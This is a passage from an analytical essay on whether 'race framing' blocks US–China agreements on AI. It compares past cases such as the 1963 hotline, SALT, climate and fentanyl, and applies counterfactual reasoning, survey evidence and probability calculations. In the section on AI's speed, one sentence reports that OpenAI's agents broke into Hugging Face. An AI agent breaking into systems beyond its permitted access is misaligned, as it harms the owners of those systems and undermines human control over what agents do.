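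Some of these entries, especially the levels, are judgement calls because the two governments often describe the same meeting differently. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the readouts of the May 2026 summit and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed stability, but Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

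### Patterns in the six cases

Leaders reached narrow agreements while accusing the rival (the hotline and hacking cases), while describing a shared danger (climate), and while doing both at once (AI in 2026). So race framing, or something close to it, does not rule out talks, joint statements or an emergency line.

None of the six cases produced verified limits. Hacking and fentanyl came closest: China accepted restrictions on its own people and companies, but the United States got no right to inspect anything. In both cases the United States was accusing China, and it also had something to threaten or trade. The obvious thing to trade for limits on AI would be advanced chips, which American officials refused to discuss in Geneva. Race framing could make a deal harder by making the most valuable American concession look like surrender. But it isn't an absolute obstacle, since the Trump administration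 has licensed some chip sales to China.

All the available checks could be done from outside the other country, so no country had to admit foreign inspectors. The AI incident channel doesn't yet pass even the simplest check, which is whether the line works. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, by mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

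How long an agreement lasted had little to do with how leaders described the threat. The hotline came out of the most hostile relationship and has lasted longest. The climate deal had the friendliest language, but a change of president and a quarrel over Taiwan interrupted the cooperation.

### What a list of successes leaves out

All six cases are in the table because the two sides agreed on something. This selection leaves out most of the evidence that would support the blocking view, which is about agreements that never happened. It also favors the enabling view. The table includes the Cuban crisis because a deal followed it, but leaves out the 2023 balloon incident, which led to a refused phone call.

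Suppose diplomats attempt 20 agreements under race framing and succeed in 5, and attempt 20 without it and succeed in 15. The framing has cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. Now suppose they attempt 10 under race framing and succeed in 5, and attempt 30 without it and succeed in 15. The success rate is 50% either way, so the framing has no effect. A researcher who studies only the successes sees 5 and 15 in both cases, and so can't tell whether the framing had an effect.

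Space is a good example of failed cooperation between the same two countries. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in American budget law, has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "coordinate bilaterally in any way with China", as quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. The ban applies even when no money changes hands, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. NASA can go ahead if the FBI certifies a project and Congress receives notice. NASA has used this exception for aviation and Earth science, and once discussed with China's space agency how an American orbiter might observe the landing site of the Chinese lunar probe Chang'e-4. But the space policy specialist Brian Weeden, quoted in The Space Review, said that although the amendment does not prohibit cooperation, "the effect of it has been to prohibit it".

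When China lent out rock and soil that its Chang'e-5 mission had brought back from the Moon, the ban kept NASA from paying Americans to study them. Timothy Glotch, the only American planetary scientist to receive a sample, had to rely on money from his own university, according to Live Science's *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners*. Congress renewed the ban in January 2026, four months before Trump's visit to Beijing.

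The amendment is meant to keep Chinese government scientists from learning about American space technology, which is close to race framing. It is better evidence for the blocking view than anything in the table, because it turned fear of a rival's progress into a law that has outlasted several changes in relations. Still, Congress might have passed something similar out of ordinary concern for military secrets. The word "race" also can't have been the decisive obstacle, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon and still docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975.

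The nuclear arms talks of 2023 failed for a different reason. American and Chinese officials met on 6 November, nine days before the Woodside summit, in their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. On 17 July 2024 China announced that it would not hold another round for the time being. It blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). Washington had approved just over $1 billion of these sales since the meeting, according to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). The State Department replied that linking the two subjects increased the risk of an arms race.

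This appears to repeat the pattern of August 2022 and support the symptom view, but the stated reason may not be the whole reason. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to disappointing earlier discussions between the two countries' arms control experts and suspects that Beijing had other motives. China also has a much smaller arsenal than the United States, so it had less to gain from talks about limits.

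Four months after China refused to continue the nuclear talks, Xi endorsed the Lima sentence on human control over nuclear decisions. Governments therefore don't have to reach the four levels of agreement in order. A statement that requires nothing of them can be easier to agree on than a second meeting about an important issue.

The 16 months without official AI talks, from January 2025 to May 2026, are a third failure, and they fall between two of the table's successes. With these three failures added, the record looks less encouraging. The failures had at least two different causes, a law aimed at the rival's technology and a dispute over Taiwan, and only the law resembles what the blocking view describes.

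### Arms limits under a stronger threat

Soviet–American arms control tests the highest level of agreement better than any of the six cases, because the two governments reached checked limits while each treated the other as the main threat to its survival. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, after Washington called off a planned 1968 opening because Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for missile defence, later reduced to one, and an interim agreement largely froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. This disproves the claim that threat language always prevents limits. But the negotiators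 limited what satellites could count and left out the number of warheads on each missile, which then rose steeply. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up in launchers, so neither country was giving up a clear lead or accepting permanent second place. The ABM Treaty held until the United States withdrew in 2002, but the Senate never ratified the follow-on treaty of 1979, partly because Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan. AI lacks both of the conditions that helped in 1972, because the United States is ahead and nobody has found a feature of a dangerous model that is as easy to count as a missile silo.

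### Why six cases can't isolate the framing

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called one way of finding causes the method of difference. A researcher compares two cases that match in every relevant respect except one. If the outcome occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause, or at least part of it. A doctor who gives a drug to only one of two identical patients is using this method.

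Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, points out that Mill sometimes wrote as if everything else had to be identical, which is more than the method needs when there are many cases. It is enough that the other causes of the outcome don't vary systematically with the cause under test. Random differences tend to cancel out across hundreds of cases but not across six, and some of the differences here aren't random.

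The best-matched pair among the six cases is probably the climate announcement of November 2014 and the hacking agreement of September 2015. The same two presidents reached both deals, at summits less than a year apart. In 2014 the two sides described a shared danger, while in 2015 Washington accused Beijing of theft. Both summits produced a joint statement, so by Mill's method the framing made no difference to that outcome. But the United States was also threatening sanctions in 2015, which it wasn't in 2014. If accusations make an agreement less likely and threats of sanctions make it more likely, the two effects could have cancelled out, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

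A simple count shows the general problem. Fearon gives the usual formula for degrees of freedom, which measure how much evidence is left over to test an explanation:

$$\text{degrees of freedom} = \text{cases} - \text{explanatory variables} - 1.$$

The table has six cases and four possible explanations (the named threat, the trigger, the cost and the scope for checking), which leaves one degree of freedom (six minus four, minus one). Adding the state of relations and the identity of the rival lowers that to minus one. Many different explanations then fit all six cases perfectly, and the cases can't show which is right. Fearon argues that calling a small study qualitative doesn't solve this problem, and that it still needs more real cases or explicit counterfactuals.

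Even six is a generous count, because five of the cases are partly repeated observations of one relationship. They involve the same two governments, and Xi was in power for all five. The Woodside summit restarted cooperation on fentanyl and opened the AI talks on the same day, and Beijing stopped both the climate and fentanyl talks in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The Straits Times reports that the 2026 AI agreements came alongside plans for each country to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods.

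The framing also varies with the subject, which Fearon's condition rules out. Americans blamed China for hacking and fentanyl because Chinese hackers and chemical companies were doing the damage. They described climate change as a common danger because both countries cause it and both suffer from it. So an effect of the subject can easily be mistaken for an effect of the language. Comparing different periods of the fentanyl case avoids this problem because the subject stayed the same, but relations between the two countries often changed along with the language.

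The Wolf Amendment and the abandoned nuclear talks help a little because they add cases without agreement, but they also introduce other possible explanations, such as an act of Congress and unequal arsenals. The method of difference requires a negotiation on one subject, under stable relations, in which only the framing changes, and US–China AI diplomacy has not yet included one.

### How analogies mislead

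Officials compare cases too, usually in a hurry and with only one or two in mind. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) examines the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that leaders use historical analogies to decide what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake, and which options are likely to work, not only to justify a policy they have already chosen. Khong attributes their mistakes to a psychological tendency to choose the analogy that comes to mind most easily, often because of a surface resemblance, and to keep it when the evidence goes against it.

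In his notes on Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote, "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." He was referring to the 1938 agreement in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts how Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich. Johnson had used the analogy to decide how much was at stake before he had properly examined whether North Vietnam resembled Nazi Germany. Khong has since given similar warnings about using the Cold War as a guide to US–China relations, in an article summarized by Kramer and Muttreja (2022) in *International relations*.

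In the AI debate, too, the choice of analogy strongly influences which policy people support. Someone who thinks of the Manhattan Project will want to finish first, someone who thinks of the 1963 hotline will want to talk to the other side, and someone who thinks of Munich will see any deal as appeasement. A comparison that starts from hotlines and climate targets also leans towards optimism, because rivals reached agreement in those cases.

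Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, use the nuclear analogy more carefully than most. They argue that the United States and China can compete over AI and still cooperate on its dangers, because Washington and Moscow competed over nuclear weapons and reactors while also signing arms control treaties and installing hotlines. The history supports this claim. They also expected Trump's taste for deals to create openings with Beijing, and the agreements of 2026 have partly confirmed this.

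The analogy is weaker on verification. They suggest that the two countries could check each other's commitments by tracking the use of computing power, and they cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The treaties limited the size of explosions, which the scientists could measure, whereas computing power is only an indirect sign of what a model can do. By their own account, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model beat several leading American models with a fraction of the computing power. A limit on computing power would still be useful, but it would constrain the danger less tightly than a limit on explosions did.

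USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who said that a "perfect analogy" is a contradiction in terms. Differences between two cases weaken an analogy only if they affect the conclusion someone wants to draw. The 1963 hotline is good evidence that bitter rivals can install an emergency line, but almost no evidence that they would open their laboratories to inspectors.

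### Four features of AI that no other case combines

None of the four non-AI cases has all four of the following features, though some cases have some of them. These features can bias the comparison with AI by making an agreement look easier to reach than it would be and the race framing look less important than it is.

Private companies build the most powerful AI systems. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments owned the weapons and operated the hotline, so they could carry out their promises themselves. For AI, each government would first have to make its own companies report and obey. The earlier cases therefore make agreement on AI look too easy, although fentanyl does so less because Beijing had to police thousands of chemical firms. The cases probably also understate the effect of framing, because American AI companies gain from the idea of a race with China, while Chinese chemical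 companies had no similar argument to make to Beijing.

AI also changes much faster than the subjects of the other agreements. The SALT negotiators needed two and a half years to agree on launchers that would stay in service for decades, and China's climate target was 16 years ahead. The presidents agreed on AI talks in May 2026, and the first session was still reportedly set for September when the Washington Examiner published *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) in July. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The older cases look more encouraging than they should, because an agreement on AI could be obsolete by the time officials sign it. Delay also matters more for AI. If race framing postponed agreements by only a year or two, that would hardly matter for the climate, but it could be most of the period in which a particular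 AI limit was worth having. However, a fast-moving technology also produces more frequent scares, which give leaders more occasions to act.

The same AI system can have military and commercial value, so a government that accepts a limit may give up both economic growth and military strength. The climate targets did not directly weaken either country's military, while the 2015 hacking agreement may have eroded partly because commercial and military purposes were hard to separate. Here too the comparison makes agreement look too easy, at least for limits on development. It is much less misleading for limits on particular uses, since leaders can promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions without giving up any model. Race framing probably matters more where military and commercial value mix, because a leader who expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage will see even a civilian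 safety rule as a military concession.

The danger from AI is less certain than the dangers in the older cases. Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and American officials can count deaths from fentanyl. Experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and the Chinese delegation in Geneva reportedly treated that risk as theoretical. A warning about a shared danger is harder to act on when the other side can doubt the danger, so the older cases again make agreement look too easy. They may also understate how much words matter, because leaders depend more on how other people describe a threat when the evidence is thin. That could increase both the harm from race framing and the benefit from honest warnings about a shared danger. The effect may weaken as evidence accumulates, since one alarming model changed attitudes in Washington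 within weeks.

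## Testing the claim that AI agreements would have come without the race framing

Six cases can't isolate the effect of race framing, so the blocking view depends heavily on the other method Fearon described, which is to imagine AI diplomacy without the framing and work out what would have followed. Many historians distrust this exercise, and E. H. Carr called it a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", which people construct to support a view they already hold. These are easy to construct about AI policy. A critic of chip controls can imagine an agreement that the controls prevented, and someone who distrusts Beijing can imagine Beijing breaking it.

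According to Levy, the first systematic rules for such arguments appeared in Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, borrowed several of them for his own list of eight, and Levy later revised the rules again. The lists overlap on five demands:

1. State exactly what changes and what would have followed.
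2. Check that the change is compatible with everything the argument holds fixed (cotenability).
3. Change as little of history as possible.
4. State the principles that link the change to the outcome.
5. Look for consequences of those principles that someone can check in the real world.

Lebow is more sceptical than the others about the last two, because he thinks international relations has no generally accepted theories to supply the links. He asks only that writers state their assumptions. He thinks the rules can eliminate bad counterfactuals but can't prove a good one.

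### An exact claim

Levy uses the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 to show how much it matters to state a counterfactual exactly. Austria might have reacted differently if the assassin had missed, if he had killed only the archduke's wife, or if nobody had tried. "No war" could mean no war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or for several years.

The claim that the United States and China would have agreed on AI without the race framing is vague because it doesn't specify whose language changes. American officials could drop the race framing while company leaders kept using it, and China has competitive language of its own. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and China's AI+ framework describes the technology as "a new focus of international competition". This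 language is milder than talk of winning a war, but it would remain even if Americans changed their tone.

A testable version of the claim might begin in January 2025, with senior American officials describing advanced AI as a danger to both countries instead of presenting it as a race with China. Chip controls, tariffs and Taiwan policy would stay as they were. The two governments would then continue the talks begun in Geneva and agree on an incident channel by the end of 2025, instead of in September 2026.

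Adding detail to the scenario would not improve it, because each detail makes it less probable. The short period does help, because each further year leaves more time for other events to affect the outcome. A claim about 2025 is therefore much easier to assess than a claim about everything lost to race framing since 2017.

### The smallest useful change

Levy recommends imagining changes that could easily have happened, such as a failed assassination or a different result in a close election. For AI, the easiest change to imagine is a different first line for the AI Action Plan of July 2025, but that alone seems very unlikely to have revived the talks. The historian Paul Schroeder complained that, in general, small changes alter too little to be informative and large ones alter too much.

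A different result in the American election of November 2024 would have replaced Trump's tariffs, advisers and taste for deals along with his language. A change that large can remove the situation being studied. In Lebow's example, Richard Nixon might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba if he had won in 1960. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, so there might have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in. In the same way, a president who never talked about an AI race might not have held the trade summits at which the 2026 agreements came about. A new president can also choose the same policy. The political scientist Frank Harvey argues that Al Gore would probably have gone to war in Iraq too. A Democratic successor to Biden would have inherited chip controls that Jake Sullivan wanted to keep.

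Some scholars accept only alternatives that leaders considered. Continuing the Geneva talks meets this standard, since Sullivan says he advised the incoming team to do so. Levy adds that an option is not a small change if leaders passed it over because they thought its drawbacks too great or feared a reaction at home. This is a problem for the blocking view. If Sullivan is right that Trump's team lacked interest in the talks, continuing them would have been a small change, but race framing wasn't the reason for dropping them. If Aalok Mehta's explanation is right, the framing was the reason, but removing it would have meant changing the minds of much of the government.

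### What else would have had to be different

Cotenability is the hardest of the five demands to meet. The standard example of failure comes from the economic historian Robert Fogel. He argued that without railways, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century, partly because people would have had a reason to invent the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars would have been able to build railways.

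Elster also thought that a counterfactual should not remove something that had to happen. Fearon disagrees, and asks instead whether changing one thing would force changes in other things that also affect the outcome. So even if race framing was inevitable, that would not count against the blocking view. A critic would have to show that without it, Washington would also have differed in some other way that made agreement more or less likely. Fearon expects such forced changes to be less of a problem for small causes, such as a single policy decision, than for large ones, such as nationalism, and race framing is closer to the large kind.

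Much depends on where the framing came from. If it grew out of the rivalry, a Washington without the framing would also have had a milder rivalry with Beijing, and any extra agreements might be due to the friendlier relationship rather than the change in language. If companies promoted the framing for their own reasons, it is much easier to imagine removing it without changing the rivalry. Transformer reports that some of the framing's advocates were after government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns, though others were probably sincere.

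The race framing probably came both from real rivalry with China and from companies with a commercial interest in promoting it. Samm Sacks describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, companies chose the China argument because it already worked on officials. The most defensible counterfactual therefore removes the companies' campaign but leaves officials as suspicious of China as they were.

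In that world, AI would have been one more subject in a hostile relationship, like fentanyl or nuclear arms. Judging by those subjects, talks would have started at summits, stopped over Taiwan or tariffs, and started again. Intermittent talks would have been somewhat better than 16 months without official talks, but they would not obviously have led to anything stronger than the agreements of 2026.

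Without the race framing, the scare that revived the talks might not have happened. American companies won public support for infrastructure and relief from regulation partly by invoking China. With less of either, a model like Mythos might have arrived later, and officials would have had less reason to call for talks in May 2026. The delay might have been small, because the companies also race each other. But anyone who argues that the same scare would have led to talks without the framing has to explain why the scare would still have happened.

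### From softer words to an agreement

A complete counterfactual also needs to explain each step between the changed words and the agreement. For an incident channel to exist by the end of 2025, at least four things would have had to happen: American officials offered to continue the talks, Chinese leaders believed the change of tone was sincere, the two sides found an agenda both accepted, and no quarrel over trade or Taiwan interrupted the talks.

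Lebow points out that the probabilities of such steps multiply. His example is deliberately silly: Mozart lives to 65, his new musical style holds romanticism in check, nationalism stays mild and there are no world wars. With five steps, each as likely as not, the chance of the whole story is about 3%. If each of the four AI steps has a probability of 0.7, given the steps before it, the chance of all four is

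$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24.$$

If each step has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole story rises to 0.66. These numbers are invented, but they show how a story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step sounds likely. Lebow also warns that the improbability of one path to agreement doesn't make the actual outcome inevitable, since other paths may have existed.

The evidence for the four steps is uneven. Mehta's remark supports the idea that the framing discouraged American officials from offering talks. Xiao describes a "cycle of mistrust" that race language feeds, so Chinese leaders would be more willing to believe a softer tone, but only if the language is a large part of what they distrust. In Sullivan's experience, Chinese officials were suspicious of any American proposal to limit a capability. Interruptions were also unusually hard to avoid in 2025, because a trade war ran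 from February until the Busan meeting in October.

Even if the first months had gone well, a later event might have pushed the two countries back towards what actually happened. In 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku, and some accounts treat the attack as the cause of American escalation. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you missed one, another would soon come along. Levy uses the remark to argue that a counterfactual must allow for other events that could have had the same effect. For AI, an obvious example is the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, which showed how close Chinese developers had come to American ones. An administration that had given up race language could well have returned to it within weeks.

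### Three other obstacles

Hindsight can bias readers toward concluding that stronger agreements would have been absent even without the race framing. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, explains that people raise their estimate of an event's probability once it has happened, and that scholars add to the effect by supplying ever more explanations for it. He and a colleague interviewed politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Nearly all of them thought the outcome was inevitable, yet they insisted that the parts they had worked on could easily have failed. The wording of a question also affects such judgments. Lebow and Philip Tetlock asked experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when every violent alternative became impossible. The two answers should have matched, but the experts saw substantially more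 room for chance when asked about the alternatives.

Chip export controls are the first candidate for a cause that would have been enough to prevent agreement even without the race framing. A change of language in 2025 would almost certainly not have ended them, because they were already in force and had support in both parties. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favoured restricting AI exports to adversaries. If the race framing had never taken hold in 2017–2021, the controls might have been narrower or come later, so over the longer period they are partly an effect of the framing. They clearly made China less cooperative in Geneva, but they didn't prevent the Lima statement or the 2026 agreements. They could be enough to prevent limits on development if China refuses to accept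 any while Washington restricts its computing power.

Without the race framing, limits on AI would have been almost as hard to verify, because satellites can't show what a model can do. Friendlier governments might have paid for more research on inspection methods or let foreign inspectors into data centres sooner, but that would have taken years. The difficulty of verification is therefore the strongest competing explanation for the absence of verified limits, and it would probably have been enough to prevent them on its own. It doesn't explain why the two governments stopped talking in 2025, because talks need no verification. It matters only modestly for an incident channel, since a government can report an accident without opening its laboratories, although the other side can't tell what the report leaves out.

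American hostility to China predates the current AI debate, and much of it had nothing to do with AI. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, note that the Biden administration had already called China a threat and that its top Asia official had said the period of engagement "has come to an end". They list China's military assertiveness, the crackdown in Hong Kong and the detention of Uyghurs among the reasons. All of these would have remained if officials had talked about AI differently. Some of the hostility was already about technology, though, and the Senate had just approved $250 billion to strengthen American competitiveness. But hostility alone hasn't been enough to prevent agreement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) starts from the historical evidence that dialogue can coexist with strategic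 rivalry, and the earlier cases support this. Hostility better explains why agreements are narrow and why talks break off.

The lack of verified limits is thus much more clearly overdetermined than the end of the official talks in January 2025. The difficulty of verification could by itself explain the lack of limits, but none of the three obstacles was clearly enough to end the talks. The race framing, or the new team's lack of interest, therefore explains more of why the talks ended.

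### Does changing the framing change opinions?

If race framing blocks agreement, cooperation should go better where the framing has less influence. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 contest essay, reports that during Trump's second term, policy cooperation broke down while cooperation on AI governance research intensified, through channels such as a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Researchers were exposed to the same framing as everyone else, and it did not stop them. But researchers don't answer to voters or control the military, and the symptom view also predicts that a rivalry between governments will affect governments most.

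Survey experiments are a more direct test, because they can vary only the message. No published experiment seems to compare race framing with no race framing and then measure support for cooperating with China on AI. The closest is part of Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it, all the respondents first read that leading analysts believe a US–China AI arms race is beginning. A control group read nothing more. Others read one of three short news articles, which argued that:

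- the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- an arms race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all.

Respondents then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep up with China, even if that risked worsening the race. The other called for working hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

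The articles did little to change respondents' preferences about cooperation. The nationalist message had no detectable effect on agreement with either statement. The plain warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI, though its *Executive summary* describes the same result as a slight decrease. The 27% may be a shift on the answer scale, not a share of people. Respondents also didn't see military investment and cooperation as opposites, since the correlation between their answers on the two was only −0.05.

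This experiment is weak evidence against the idea that race language turns the public against cooperation, mainly because the control group had also just read about an arms race. It can show whether more race language has an effect, but not what happens without any. It is also an old survey of ordinary Americans, and one short article is little exposure compared with years of speeches by presidents and company heads.

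A much smaller pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, points in a different direction. Its 42 participants came from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk. About half first imagined being an American president whose advisers report a Chinese breakthrough in AI. That group gave a 19% chance that the two countries would at some point pause AI development together, against 13% in the other group, and a 20% chance of a jointly monitored international research project, against 13%. This fits the enabling view, because the alarm came from a rival's success. But with about 21 people in each group, differences of six or seven points could easily be chance. The participants were also asked how likely cooperation was, not whether they wanted it.

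Polls that don't randomly assign messages can test a different link in the argument, the belief that voters would punish a president for cooperating. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, while 22% called it not too important or not important at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of AI as a race. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for a coalition of artists.

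A president who wanted an agreement with Beijing could probably have defended it to voters. If the race framing did make an agreement politically harder, it more likely did so among officials, donors and members of Congress, whom these polls don't measure. The polls also had no direct question about a deal with China. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of international coordination and 26% against, but its question was about coordinating with allies.

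Public opinion in China may also limit agreement. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules on AI to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. People who saw AI as riskier wanted more emphasis on safety and less on innovation, while support for international rules was stronger among people who favour international collaboration in general. If leaders think the same way, alarm about AI might lead to stricter domestic laws more readily than to international agreements.

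### A pilot study of other turning points

Scoblic and colleagues tested a related belief, that American policy mistakes caused the decline in relations with China. They couldn't rerun history, so they asked the narrower question of how much experts would change their view of the present and the future if some past event had gone differently.

One study drew on interviews with 15 experts on US–China relations and the work of many others. It sorted their opinions into four schools by how aggressive they thought China's intentions were and how strong they thought its capabilities were. It condensed each school's views into an 800-word essay and then an 80-word summary, and estimated the probabilities the school's members would assign to various beliefs. For example, it estimated that the school most worried about China would assign an 80% probability to China being "more aggressive", and the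 least worried school 30%.

The study then estimated the probability that each of the four schools would assign to five futures: a Chinese military attack within ten years, a large Chinese lead in technology, military parity with the United States, unexpected economic trouble in China, and cooperation that benefits both countries. Finally, it considered four altered pasts, in which the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to build up its defences, taken a tougher line in the 2012 dispute over Scarborough Shoal, stayed in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade deal, or not invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. For each altered past, the study revised the schools' estimates of China's intentions and capabilities and recalculated the forecasts with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. This gave 80 new forecasts, 20 for each altered past, to compare with the original 20.

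Hardly any of the forecasts changed much, and none went from likely to unlikely. The school most committed to arming Taiwan lowered its forecast of a Chinese attack only from 39% to 32% for a better-defended Taiwan. The largest of the four changes to history, avoiding the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, lowered the estimated likelihood of a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by three percentage points.

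The study is described as a pilot and lists five ways to read its results. Attaching numbers to loose opinions may be misleading. The study may misrepresent the experts, since its probabilities are the researchers' estimates of what each school believes, not the experts' own forecasts. It may have tested the wrong events, and it mentions China's entry to the World Trade Organization and Trump's trade war as others worth testing. Experts might reject the results because their opinions don't follow from their own premises. Or the supposed turning points may have mattered little.

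The design also leaves out some ways race framing could matter. An altered past can affect a forecast only by changing beliefs about intentions and capabilities, but race framing could also work by, for instance, making an American official afraid to propose talks. The study didn't include AI or measure agreements either. It does bear on a question that James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, asked of past decisions: "were they consequentially wrong?" The American decisions that experts had singled out as turning points made little difference to any school's forecasts in the model, which lends some support to the symptom view.

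### How likely is it that the framing was necessary?

Some invented numbers help to show what the blocking view has to claim. Let "none" mean that the two governments had no incident channel by the end of 2025. Suppose the probability of this was 0.90 with race framing and would have been 0.75 without it. The probability that the framing was necessary for the failure is then

$$\frac{P(\text{none}\mid\text{framing})-P(\text{none}\mid\text{no framing})}{P(\text{none}\mid\text{framing})}=\frac{0.90-0.75}{0.90}\approx 0.17.$$

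Of 100 hypothetical histories with the race framing, 90 end without a channel. Without the framing, 75 of the same 100 histories end without one. If the framing never helps, removing it turns 15 of the 90 failures into successes, or a proportion of 0.17. In the other 75 failures, something else would have prevented the channel anyway.

This calculation depends on two assumptions. One is that the framing never produces an agreement that would otherwise have failed, which contradicts the enabling view. If the framing can help, the 10 successes with it might all have been failures without it. All 25 successes without the framing would then come from the original 90 failures, which gives an upper bound of 25/90, or about 0.28. For these inputs, the true value is between 0.17 and 0.28.

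The other assumption is that the histories with and without the framing are otherwise alike, which is the numerical version of cotenability. If about half of the 15-point gap really came from a milder rivalry in the histories without the framing, then holding the rivalry fixed would put the probability of no channel without the framing at about 0.82, and the result would fall from 0.17 to 0.09.

| Probability of no agreement with framing | Probability without framing | Framing necessary, if it never helps | Upper bound, if it may help |
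|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The bottom row might describe checked limits, which were very unlikely whatever language was used. A committed supporter of the blocking view would choose something like the 0.50 row, but would then have to explain why half of the histories without race framing produce a channel by the end of a year of trade war.

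The race framing can do harm even if its probability of necessity is low. If the probability of having no channel is 0.90 with the framing and 0.75 without it, removing the framing raises the chance of a channel from 10% to 25%. An official deciding how to talk about AI next year might reasonably care about those 15 points, even though a historian explaining why the channel didn't exist in 2025 would mostly look at other causes.

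Fearon adds that a cause should make its effect more likely in general, as well as pass this kind of test. If Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Mark Antony might have ignored her and later history might have been different, but nobody lists her nose among the causes of the First World War. Race framing meets Fearon's added standard better than the nose does, because it has a plausible mechanism, but it didn't stop the two governments from agreeing to talk in 2026.

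### What the agreements of 2026 should change

A second calculation shows how far the 2026 agreements should move someone who held the blocking view in its strong form, in which race framing prevents agreements while it lasts. Suppose that person gave the view a probability of 0.40 at the start of the year, and that agreements like those of 2026 were a third as likely if the view was true as if it was false. For example, the view might have given them a probability of 0.20, and its rivals 0.60. Prior odds of 0.40 to 0.60 are two to three. Multiplying by one third gives

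$$\frac{0.40}{0.60}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{2}{9},\qquad \frac{2/9}{1+2/9}\approx 0.18.$$

The view loses more than half of its probability but survives. Other inputs give quite different answers:

| Prior for the blocking view | Ratio 1/10 | Ratio 1/3 | Ratio 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

As with Lima, the weak version of the view loses almost nothing, because its ratio is close to 1 and 0.40 stays about 0.40.

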